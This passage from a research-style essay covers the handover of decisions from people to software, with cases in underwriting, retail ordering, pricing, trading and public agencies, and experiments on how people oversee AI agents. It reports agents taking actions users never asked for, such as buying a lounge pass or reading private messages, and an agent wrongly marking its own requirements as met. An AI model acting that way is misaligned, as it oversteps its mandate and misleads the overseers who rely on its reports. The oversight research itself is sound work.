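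The newer systems that Davenport and Harris described were part of the normal flow of work. Incoming data started the analysis, so nobody had to notice a problem first. Andrews (2005), in *"No touch" service*, quotes their observation that such systems were "typically triggered without human intervention", although people still dealt with some exceptions. *Decision Evolution*, Davenport's column in the magazine CIO, lists decisions such as whether to grant a loan, what to charge a particular customer and which delivery truck to reroute. Most of these decisions were frequent and urgent, and depended on factors that people already understood well. He expected the systems to remove many entry-level jobs that call for judgement and calculation. When Power (2007), in *Thought Leader Interview*, asked Davenport to define a decision support system, he answered that only the word "support" was becoming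 obsolete.

### Mortgage underwriting in the United States

An underwriter judges whether a lender should risk its money on a particular borrower. In the early 1990s, most American underwriters read each application themselves. They followed guidelines from their employer and from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. When homeowners rushed to refinance in 1992 and 1993, lenders couldn't keep up. Approved loans took two months on average to close, according to *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003), a paper by Freddie Mac employees.

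The lender Countrywide had already started work on a program called CLUES because it couldn't find enough qualified underwriters. *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995) explains that when CLUES approved a loan, Countrywide funded it without further review, and that a human underwriter reviewed the rest. Freddie Mac began piloting its own system, Loan Prospector, in 1994, and Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter at about the same time. For most ordinary loans, Loan Prospector gave one of two answers, "accept" or "caution". Some lenders put every application through Loan Prospector or Desktop Underwriter and had their underwriters read only those the system didn't accept.

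The underwriters were therefore handling exceptions almost from the start. A customer's application still started the process, but software now judged it first. An underwriter could approve a loan marked "caution" after reviewing it by hand. However, she had no say over the rules, and she couldn't read them because Freddie Mac kept its algorithm secret.

Lenders took most of a decade to adopt the systems. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that in early 1997 less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system. The systems connected poorly to lenders' other software, neither company accepted results from the other's system, and in 1995 a Loan Prospector approval cost about $400. Use jumped in 1998, when another refinancing boom would otherwise have forced lenders to hire many underwriters at once, and levelled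 off at just over 60% in 2001.

The time savings fell far short of what lenders had hoped. American Banker's *So far they haven't automated deciding which system to use* described lenders who wanted to cut approval from three or four weeks to three or four minutes. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that the first users of Loan Prospector closed loans only 3.6 days sooner than similar lenders, although they turned applicants down about 11 days sooner. Amdahl's law would predict this, since closing a loan involves many steps besides approving it.

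Accuracy improved more. Gates and colleagues took nearly 1,000 loans that underwriters had assessed by hand in 1993 and 1994, ran them through a reconstruction of the 1995 system, and checked which borrowers later fell 90 days behind on payments.

| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | Underwriters | Share of loans | Rate of 90-day arrears (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24% | 0.21 |
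| Accept | Caution | 21% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Caution | 28% | 1.52 |
| Caution | Accept | 28% | 1.75 |

The software and the underwriters disagreed about nearly half the loans, and where they disagreed, the software predicted arrears much better. This may be partly because underwriters often rejected an applicant for a single serious flaw, as Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) notes, whereas a statistical model can weigh that flaw against everything else. But Freddie Mac was assessing its own product, and only on loans the lender had made, so the comparison leaves out everyone the underwriters had turned away. The 2000 version of the system accepted 87% of the same loans, up from 45%, so a software update could change the decision for about 400 of these borrowers without any change in an underwriter's judgement.

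The new rules also let people borrow more. Manual guidelines typically kept debt payments below 36% of income, while Loan Prospector accepted as much as 72% from some borrowers with other strengths, such as large savings. Desktop Underwriter at first only automated Fannie Mae's existing rules, so Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could separate the effect of new rules from that of automation. Lenders mostly chose the system of whichever company they already sold loans to, so the two groups of lenders are reasonably comparable.

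Loans above two and a half times the borrower's income became about 10% more common at lenders that used Loan Prospector than at those that used Desktop Underwriter. House prices rose an extra 1.8% over three years where Loan Prospector lenders' market share was 4.4 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher. Automating the old rules had no significant effect on prices, so the harm or benefit to home buyers came mainly from the new standing instruction and much less from taking people out of the process. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also found that house prices in different counties moved more closely together after lenders in those counties began using the same system.

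Evidence about the underwriters themselves is mostly forecasts and impressions. *AU, Borrowing Costs and the Profitability of Mortgage Origination* (Feldman, 1996) reported that some industry experts expected underwriters' pay to fall, though people would still review cases in a "gray" area. An executive later said in *Improving underwriting will mean making inclusive automated models* (National Mortgage News) that few good manual underwriters remained and that many younger ones had only worked with automated systems. If that is right, the hardest applications now go to people who have had little practice with simpler cases.

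### Amazon's buyers

Amazon went through more of the intermediate stages. Its vendor managers used to work out how much of a supplier's product each warehouse needed, negotiate the price and place the order, often after a sales call from the supplier. In 2012 senior executives began to ask whether software could do this, as Alex Kantrowitz recounts in TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an extract from his book *Always Day One*. Textbook forecasting methods worked for popular products but failed for those people bought only occasionally, and Amazon had about 20 million products. The developers tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what Amazon had done.

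Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon displayed them in the software that vendor managers used for ordering, and the managers could use or ignore them. In 2015 a programme called Hands off the Wheel reversed the default, so that the system did the ordering unless someone intervened. Executives set targets for the share of decisions that staff should leave entirely to the system.

At first, vendor managers could easily override the system. In an example from the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a manager who heard from a supplier about a coming advertising campaign could order more stock. Within about three years of the first discussions, managers who had once made these decisions themselves had to justify any override, and Kantrowitz adds that some changes needed approval from a more senior manager.

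Rules like this make the number of overrides a poor measure of forecast quality. Once managers have to defend each change, they may override less often because the forecasts have improved or because they have given up. Staff had reason to give up even when they had information the software lacked, such as the date of the advertising campaign. Elaine Kwon, a former vendor manager, thought the software was "a better model", but the evidence for its accuracy comes largely from current and former employees.

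Kantrowitz writes in a second extract in TheWrap that vendor managers became "more auditors than doers". When Amazon's system failed to forecast sales of white socks, Ralf Herbrich, who led the machine learning team, ordered a review of the data. Amazon had 58,000 colour categories, many of them misspellings, and the forecasts recovered once staff standardised them. The repair improved every later forecast that used those categories, whereas a vendor manager ordering more socks would have fixed only one order.

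Many vendor managers moved to jobs developing new products and projects. One former employee said that a team of 12 had shrunk to three in two years. Automation was not the only cause, and the team might have shrunk without it. In 2015 sales through Amazon's marketplace, where independent merchants list their own goods, overtook those of the retail team and earned twice the profit margin. From about 2016, suppliers who wanted a short promotional deal entered the offer on a website instead of calling a vendor manager, and software decided whether Amazon would accept it and how many units to buy.

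### Petrol pricing in Germany

A company that automates its buying bears most of the cost if the software buys badly, but pricing software can benefit the company at its customers' expense.

Algorithmic pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany by mid-2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) had detailed price records but didn't know which stations had adopted the software, or when. To find possible adopters, they looked for structural breaks, which are abrupt and lasting changes in pricing behaviour, of the kind the software would produce, such as far more frequent price changes. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

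Simply comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because owners may adopt the software where they already expect profits to rise. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption at a brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations, since a headquarters doesn't choose software to suit one local market. They then looked at margins, the difference between the pump price and the station's wholesale cost.

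Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, Assad and colleagues found no change in margins when only one station adopted the software, but a 28% increase when both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would be a little over 2 cents. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Clark and Ershov conclude that the software may have softened competition. A manager who reviewed one station's prices might find nothing wrong, because the effect depends on how two stations respond to each other.

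Because this research infers adoption from prices, it can't show who could override the software or what happened to the people who had set prices before. The method detects only abrupt changes, so it also can't show how gradually each owner came to rely on the software. At some stations the software may have replaced simpler automatic pricing rules, since Clark and Ershov describe a general shift from rule-based to AI pricing.

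### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Share traders had handed decisions to software well before 2012, when the American broker Knight Capital lost control of its system. Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. A customer's order started the process, as with a human broker, but Knight's automatic router then split it into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges without anyone's approval.

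The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signalled to this function when an order was complete, without retesting the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function on, so orders with that setting activated the function when they reached the eighth server on 1 August. The function kept sending trades because it no longer registered that the orders were complete.

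In about 45 minutes, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million because of the fault.

Staff had several opportunities to limit the damage. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Exceeding the limit didn't stop new orders, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise an alarm. Technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those as well. Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect the router.

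In Baum and Laux's terms, the staff were on the loop because they could have stopped the trading. But they first tried to find out what was wrong, and the losses grew while they looked. An automatic stop at a fixed limit would have worked without a diagnosis. This fits Baum and Laux's case for setting limits beforehand, provided the limits block actions.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks traded on leftover test data, but it guarded only against that particular mistake. The 2012 losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and its parent company merged with another trading firm the following July. Knight settled the SEC's case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

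### From caseworkers to system designers

The people whose choices mattered most at Knight had written, moved and installed code, in some cases years before the orders arrived. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes a similar shift of influence in public offices, following two Dutch services that decide large numbers of individual cases.

Officials who awarded student grants once had wide discretion. They might give a young woman less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused money to students he saw arriving by car. The office began to mechanise in the mid-1960s, and automating each step required it to standardise the earlier ones. By the early 1980s, officials still had formal authority to decide, but in practice they did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal.

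A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail. The computer made the decisions, and employees typed in the forms until applicants began to submit their data electronically. An official looked at a case only if the student objected. The whole change took about 30 years.

Speeding fines changed much faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and prosecutors and judges could take the circumstances into account. That year a new system moved traffic offences out of criminal law, and a central agency began to turn camera records into fixed fines without human involvement. Drivers could still appeal to a prosecutor, but a missing road sign was no longer a reason the prosecutor could use to reduce a fine.

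Bovens and Zouridis see a gain in this because an official's prejudices no longer affect who gets a grant. They cite research in comparable agencies that found that decisions were legally sounder when expert systems fully supported them. They also report that students complained about the service and that form processors disliked their conveyor-belt work. Eventually the hundreds of officials who had handled individual cases disappeared. The remaining staff designed and managed systems, ran help desks or dealt with objections.

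Discretion moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who had to decide what a vague legal term meant before a computer could apply it. An administrative court later rejected the grants system designers' interpretation of the rules on travel expenses. A designer's misreading of a rule affects everyone until somebody corrects it, whereas an official's affects only her own cases. This is how a scheme such as Australia's unlawful Robodebt could harm so many welfare recipients.

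### Why software took over these decisions

All these organisations made the same kind of decision over and over, and could describe each case with a few recorded facts, such as a borrower's debts, last month's sales or a car's speed. For public offices, Bovens and Zouridis add the conditions that the law consists of if-then rules, the work is centralised, and managers who care about efficiency support the lawyers and system designers. They were unsure whether teaching, nursing or policing would ever change in the same way.

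Quick feedback helped some of these organisations. Amazon could soon see whether it had ordered too many socks, and a petrol station's owner could follow its margin from day to day. Borrowers may take years to default on a mortgage, so Freddie Mac relied on records of old loans whose outcomes it knew. The Dutch fines agency did not need feedback on outcomes, because the law set the penalty for a given speed.

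The volume of work seems to have led these organisations to let software decide at least as much as any improvement in accuracy did. Lenders turned to software when applications surged, the Dutch grants office had a growing number of applicants, and Amazon had more products than its staff could manage individually. The checking rule can explain this if hiring more people makes each check more expensive. But it also suggests that an organisation may stop checking during a rush, before it has measured how often the software is wrong.

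Agents that use language models may spread faster because they don't need such standardised information. An agent can read a letter or a plumber's report in its original form, so an insurer can skip much of the standardising that took the Dutch grants office decades. Agents can also attempt decisions for which the law lists interests to weigh instead of conditions to test, which Bovens and Zouridis thought much harder to automate.

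Standardising had a benefit, though, because people had to decide what the rule was before a computer could apply it. An insurer that tells an agent to "be generous to long-standing customers" has decided very little, so the model makes some of the decisions that the designer would once have made. Agents are also harder to test. The insurer could replay last year's claims, as Amazon did with its orders, but an agent's answer may depend on how a customer words a letter, and next year's letters will be different. If many insurers use the same model, they may make the same mistakes at the same time, much as American house prices moved together when lenders shared their rules.

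The cases where automation took hold are also the ones that left good records. Davenport and Harris recall others where it didn't. Doctors showed little interest in programs that diagnosed diseases, and companies struggled to capture their experts' knowledge and keep it up to date. Someone who had studied every expert system that companies tried in the 1980s would probably think the move from advice to decision much less likely than someone who had studied mortgages and Amazon would. Knight Capital skews the record toward failure instead. The SEC investigated the firm because it had disrupted the market, and had no reason to report on brokers whose routers ran for years without trouble.

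## Experiments on unrequested advice and on supervising automation

Company histories rarely show whether a result came from an arrangement or from the company's reasons for adopting it. Experiments can separate the two because the experimenter decides whether people receive advice unasked or have to request it, or whether they supervise a good system or a poor one. Such evidence is relevant to two changes at the claims desk. When the AI starts to comment on every claim, the insurer gains only if clerks use advice they didn't ask for. Later, when the AI is right about nearly every claim, the clerks must still catch the few it gets wrong.

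### Advice that arrives unasked

Medicine has the longest record of experiments on unrequested advice. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 70 randomised trials of systems that advise clinicians about particular patients, for example by pointing out that a diabetic is due for an eye test. The systems improved practice in 68% of the trials overall, in 75% of those where clinicians received the advice automatically during their work, and in none of those where they had to ask for it.

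The likely reason is that doctors ask for help only with cases they find doubtful, so a doctor who has forgotten an eye test won't ask about it. But the percentages imply that only about seven of the systems gave advice solely on request. The review also compared different systems in different trials, so those seven may have been worse in other ways. A trial that gave the same advice automatically to half its doctors and on request to the rest would be much better evidence. Developers still used the findings. For example, *Quality of prenatal and maternal care*, which describes software for rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, checks the design against the success factors that Kawamoto and colleagues had compiled.

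Larger reviews since then have been less encouraging. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) analysed 162 randomised trials. Systems that presented advice inside the software doctors use for records and orders had about a third of the odds of success of other systems. Systems that made doctors give a reason for overriding the advice had 11 times the odds of success of systems that didn't, though the margin of error was very wide. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials and found that the systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points on average.

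Decision-support software changes what clinicians do more often than it improves patients' health. Mollon, Chong and colleagues (2009), in *Features predicting the success of computerized decision support for prescribing*, found 41 randomised trials of prescribing software, which changed what clinicians did in 25 trials and improved patient outcomes in five. They had planned to test which of 28 features predicted success, but had too few trials. *Effectiveness of electronic guideline-based implementation systems in ambulatory care settings* reports mixed effects on the care patients received and no evidence of an effect on their health, although few of the trials measured it.

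Unrequested advice also takes attention. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of these overrides were justified, for instance because the patient had already taken the two drugs together for years. But doctors who learn to dismiss useless alerts may also dismiss useful ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit made a clinician 30% less likely to accept one. Repeated reminders about the same patient lowered acceptance further.

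The obvious remedy is to show fewer and better alerts. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same list of dangerous drug combinations. Only one sorted its alerts by severity, and doctors there accepted 29% of the moderately serious alerts, compared with 10% at the other hospital. They also accepted all of the most serious alerts, compared with 34%, but that was because the software wouldn't let them proceed. The hospitals may have differed in other ways too.

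Blocking a doctor's order can itself cause harm. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned clinicians to an alert that almost prevented them from combining the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. These clinicians complied with 57% of the alerts, while the comparison group took the desired action only 14% of the time. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

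An insurer's AI is therefore likely to influence more decisions if it adds a note to every file than if it answers only when clerks ask. The effect may be modest, and it will shrink if most of the notes are trivial. If the AI adds notes only to doubtful files, clerks will read a larger share of the notes, but they will also depend more on the AI to identify which files are doubtful.

### Watching a system that is usually right

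*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of the problem in process plants and cockpits. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask a person to watch the automation and do whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator needs skill to take over in an emergency, but loses it without practice. An alarm can signal that something is wrong, but then somebody must notice if the alarm fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

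She relied on earlier research into vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Even over short periods, people miss rare things more often than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

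*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a laboratory experiment in which 24 participants did three tasks at once on a simple flight simulator. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel, and monitored an automatic system that corrected faults shown on gauges. When the system missed a fault, the participant had to notice and correct it. For some participants, the system's reliability was constant, either high (it fixed 14 of every 16 faults) or low (9 of 16). For others, it alternated between the two every ten minutes.

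Participants whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of the faults it missed, compared with 82% for those whose system's reliability kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch did the job well, so the faults were visible. Participants had moved their attention to the jobs that seemed to need it, which is reasonable until the automation fails. In a follow-up, *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy handed the gauges back to participants for ten minutes in the middle of the session, and the participants monitored better afterwards. An insurer could do something similar by having clerks settle some claims without the system each week.

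The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on automation bias in which 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors if correcting took extra effort, or if they already liked AI.

Experiments like this may exaggerate the problem among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't had experts do something close to their real work, whereas five of the nine that did paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake. But expertise doesn't always protect people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced group classified 82% of the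 images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

### Better AI and worse decisions

Athey and colleagues' model of staff who "fall asleep at the wheel" predicts that people will put in less effort as the AI improves. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), with 181 professional recruiters who each assessed 44 job applications. He randomly gave some a better AI and others a worse one. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, accepted its recommendations more readily and judged the applicants less accurately. Those with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved as they went along. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

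The result means that an AI's accuracy in its developer's tests is a poor guide to the accuracy of the AI and its supervisor together, so employers have to measure that separately. It comes from a single working paper, though, and isn't enough reason to buy worse software.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on their results by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54.

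Most of these experiments date from before 2023, so AI has probably moved from the first group to the second on many tasks since then. That strengthens the case for dropping prior approval where only average accuracy matters. It is little help in judging the insurer's faulty day, because an average over ordinary cases doesn't show how well people deal with a rare failure.

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrate in a meal with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it. These three designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions, although people liked the most effective ones least.

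Having to click for advice is a form of consultation. The medical trials suggest that a clerk who must ask for advice will often fail to ask. When she does ask, though, she may judge the advice better. Requiring her to decide before she sees unrequested advice keeps some of that benefit. This works for a single judgement, such as whether the slow-leak exclusion applies, but for an agent that has spent two hours writing software, a person would have to do the same work too.

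### People in charge of agents

The largest experiment on supervising agents comes from a company with an interest in the result. In August 2026 Anthropic decided that a classifier, instead of the user, would by default approve most of Claude Code's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* cites a controlled study in support, and *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the figures. A contractor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

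The classifier wrongly allowed 116 commands, and testers refused only six of them, so a person checking after the classifier would have caught about 5% of its misses. Testers also did worse as requests accumulated, refusing about 17% of the commands early on and about 5% after more than 50 requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls this approval fatigue. But some of the decline may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who read least.

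If the insurer's clerks caught 13.6% of errors instead of 60%, checking every claim would pay for itself only above an error rate of 5.9%, up from 1.33%. But the insurer can't simply adopt the 13.6% figure, because the testers were working on somebody else's code and had nothing to lose. A classifier built to recognise dangerous commands also has an advantage when the planted error is one. And a clerk may find a plumber's report easier to judge than a programmer finds a line of shell code.

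People do better when they expect trouble. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in real work, and the average player missed a third of them. Although 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while approving at least 80% of the harmless commands. Players most often missed "npm run analyze", a command with a familiar name that runs whatever script the project has stored under "analyze". 65% of players approved it even though the game displayed the malicious script just above the request.

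These tests required only a yes or no. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed people who had more time and more ways to check. Their 36 participants each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a test, and in two it passed the test despite a hidden defect. One hidden defect was in code that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

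Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. Few of the failures were due to laziness, since participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 attempts. But they checked something specific to the task in only 40, and produced evidence of the defect in 35. In five of those 35, they didn't recognise the evidence. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. The strongest programmers found 57% of the defects and the beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Exception handlers and approvers therefore need to know the underlying work, and practice at using agents doesn't replace that knowledge.

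In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a clearer display did not reduce how often people accepted an agent's wrong answers. The researchers first watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. Ten of the 12, working with the agent, got the wrong answer when asked what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. In a test with 12 other people, participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with the old screen and 11 of 24 with the new one. They recognised wrong answers faster with the new screen, but their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted was 4.8 out of seven, up from 3.6 with the old screen. Green ticks beside the requirements may have reassured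 them, including ticks that the agent had wrongly given itself.

### Planted errors and rules written in advance

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also offers evidence on planted errors. After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had failed. They had fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half, and they fixed 51% in the second. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were more relevant and they understood the results better. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the gain, as one participant said the first results had made him think there might be a trap.

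The effect of a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it fits the older finding that people relax once a system works correctly. An insurer that planted errors would probably have to do so often and tell clerks promptly which ones they had missed. A test every six months might have little effect in the months between tests.

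Baum and Laux hoped that people who could no longer watch each decision would set good limits beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a similar idea with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. In the second group, an AI approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

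| | Approve every action | AI screens first | Write standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unwanted actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules got the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and when the agent then asked about an unwanted action, they agreed 67% of the time. People who were asked about every action agreed to 40% of the same actions. The rule writers may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, though Yan didn't test this explanation. They felt as much in control as everyone else. The comparison is less reliable because Yan assigned the last recruits only to the rules group rather than at random.

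The middle column shows the results of a small test of fewer but better alerts. Seven of the ten requests in that group concerned unwanted actions, compared with seven of 18 for people who had to approve every action, yet people in the group with fewer alerts were no stricter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, using a model in which reviewers tire, that sending them more actions can make an agent less safe. People in this test spent only a couple of minutes deciding, which may be too short for anyone to tire. The shorter list might have helped in a longer session.

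Approval prompts may also fail because people can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports, traces 31 of them partly to requests that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Yan's participants had plain descriptions of every action and still approved many they hadn't asked for, so clearer wording would solve at most part of the problem.

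Supervisors may do more good before an agent starts than while it is working. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. The agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision was based on a plan, but it didn't make people correspondingly better at correcting such actions once they were under way. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users who reviewed plans improved poor ones but sometimes spoiled good ones.

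People can also supervise an agent by taking part in each step. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, 16 people could intervene while an agent worked through a spreadsheet. They found errors that a review at the end would have missed, and they understood the task better. However, supervising each step takes much of the labour that the agent was meant to save, and close watching can narrow attention. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) supervised agents on websites designed to trick visitors. They protected themselves mainly by stopping the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, and they noticed fewer of the tricks while they concentrated on the agent.

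Critics of laws that require human oversight can cite many of these results. The results are worst for approvers who see a finished product and have little time, such as a clerk who approves 400 proposals a day. They are somewhat better for people who know the work, help to plan it or have recently seen the system fail.

### After months of use

Testing Bainbridge's warning about lost skill takes months. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did so in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In late 2021, 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland began using an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during an examination of the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI before and after the doctors started using it. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous,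 in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients.

If the whole difference came from lost skill, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the doctor missed but would previously have found. But in a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of the AI. The later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients, still below the original rate. Either the AI made up for only part of the skill they had lost, or something else had changed. In a trial, researchers would give the AI to randomly chosen doctors for some months, keep it from others, and then test everyone without it. Changes in patients or workload would affect both groups, so a difference between them would be much stronger evidence of lost skill.

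The experiments with agents are mostly randomised, but they are short. Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes. Two-thirds of the tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues set contained a defect, whereas a clerk may supervise an AI for weeks without seeing a serious mistake, and by then she may hardly look. But she might also do better than the participants, because months in the same job could teach her that the AI struggles with older policies or a certain kind of invoice, and she could check those. She also has colleagues to ask, and her name is on the decisions.

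Some participants said they checked harder because they suspected a trap, so the laboratory results may overstate how well people supervise automation at work. Another said the tasks had felt too unimportant to deserve the effort, which may have had the opposite effect. Supervision at work also involves more than responding to an approval screen. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with software developers, describes it as starting while they configure the agent and plan the task.

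## What usage records show about delegation and oversight

AI companies keep records of how customers and their own staff use their products. These records can show what people do after months with an agent. They come from real work and cover far more people than any experiment. But nobody assigned the users to groups at random, and the companies publish only summaries.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

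Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One covers Claude Code, whose sessions Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

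The two trends fit together because approval and interruption (in Baum and Laux's terms, a gate and a switch) are alternative ways to stop a bad step. Someone who approves each command can refuse any she dislikes, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns approvals off, she can stop the agent only by interrupting it.

Anthropic plausibly interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but the records don't show whether users were watching the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

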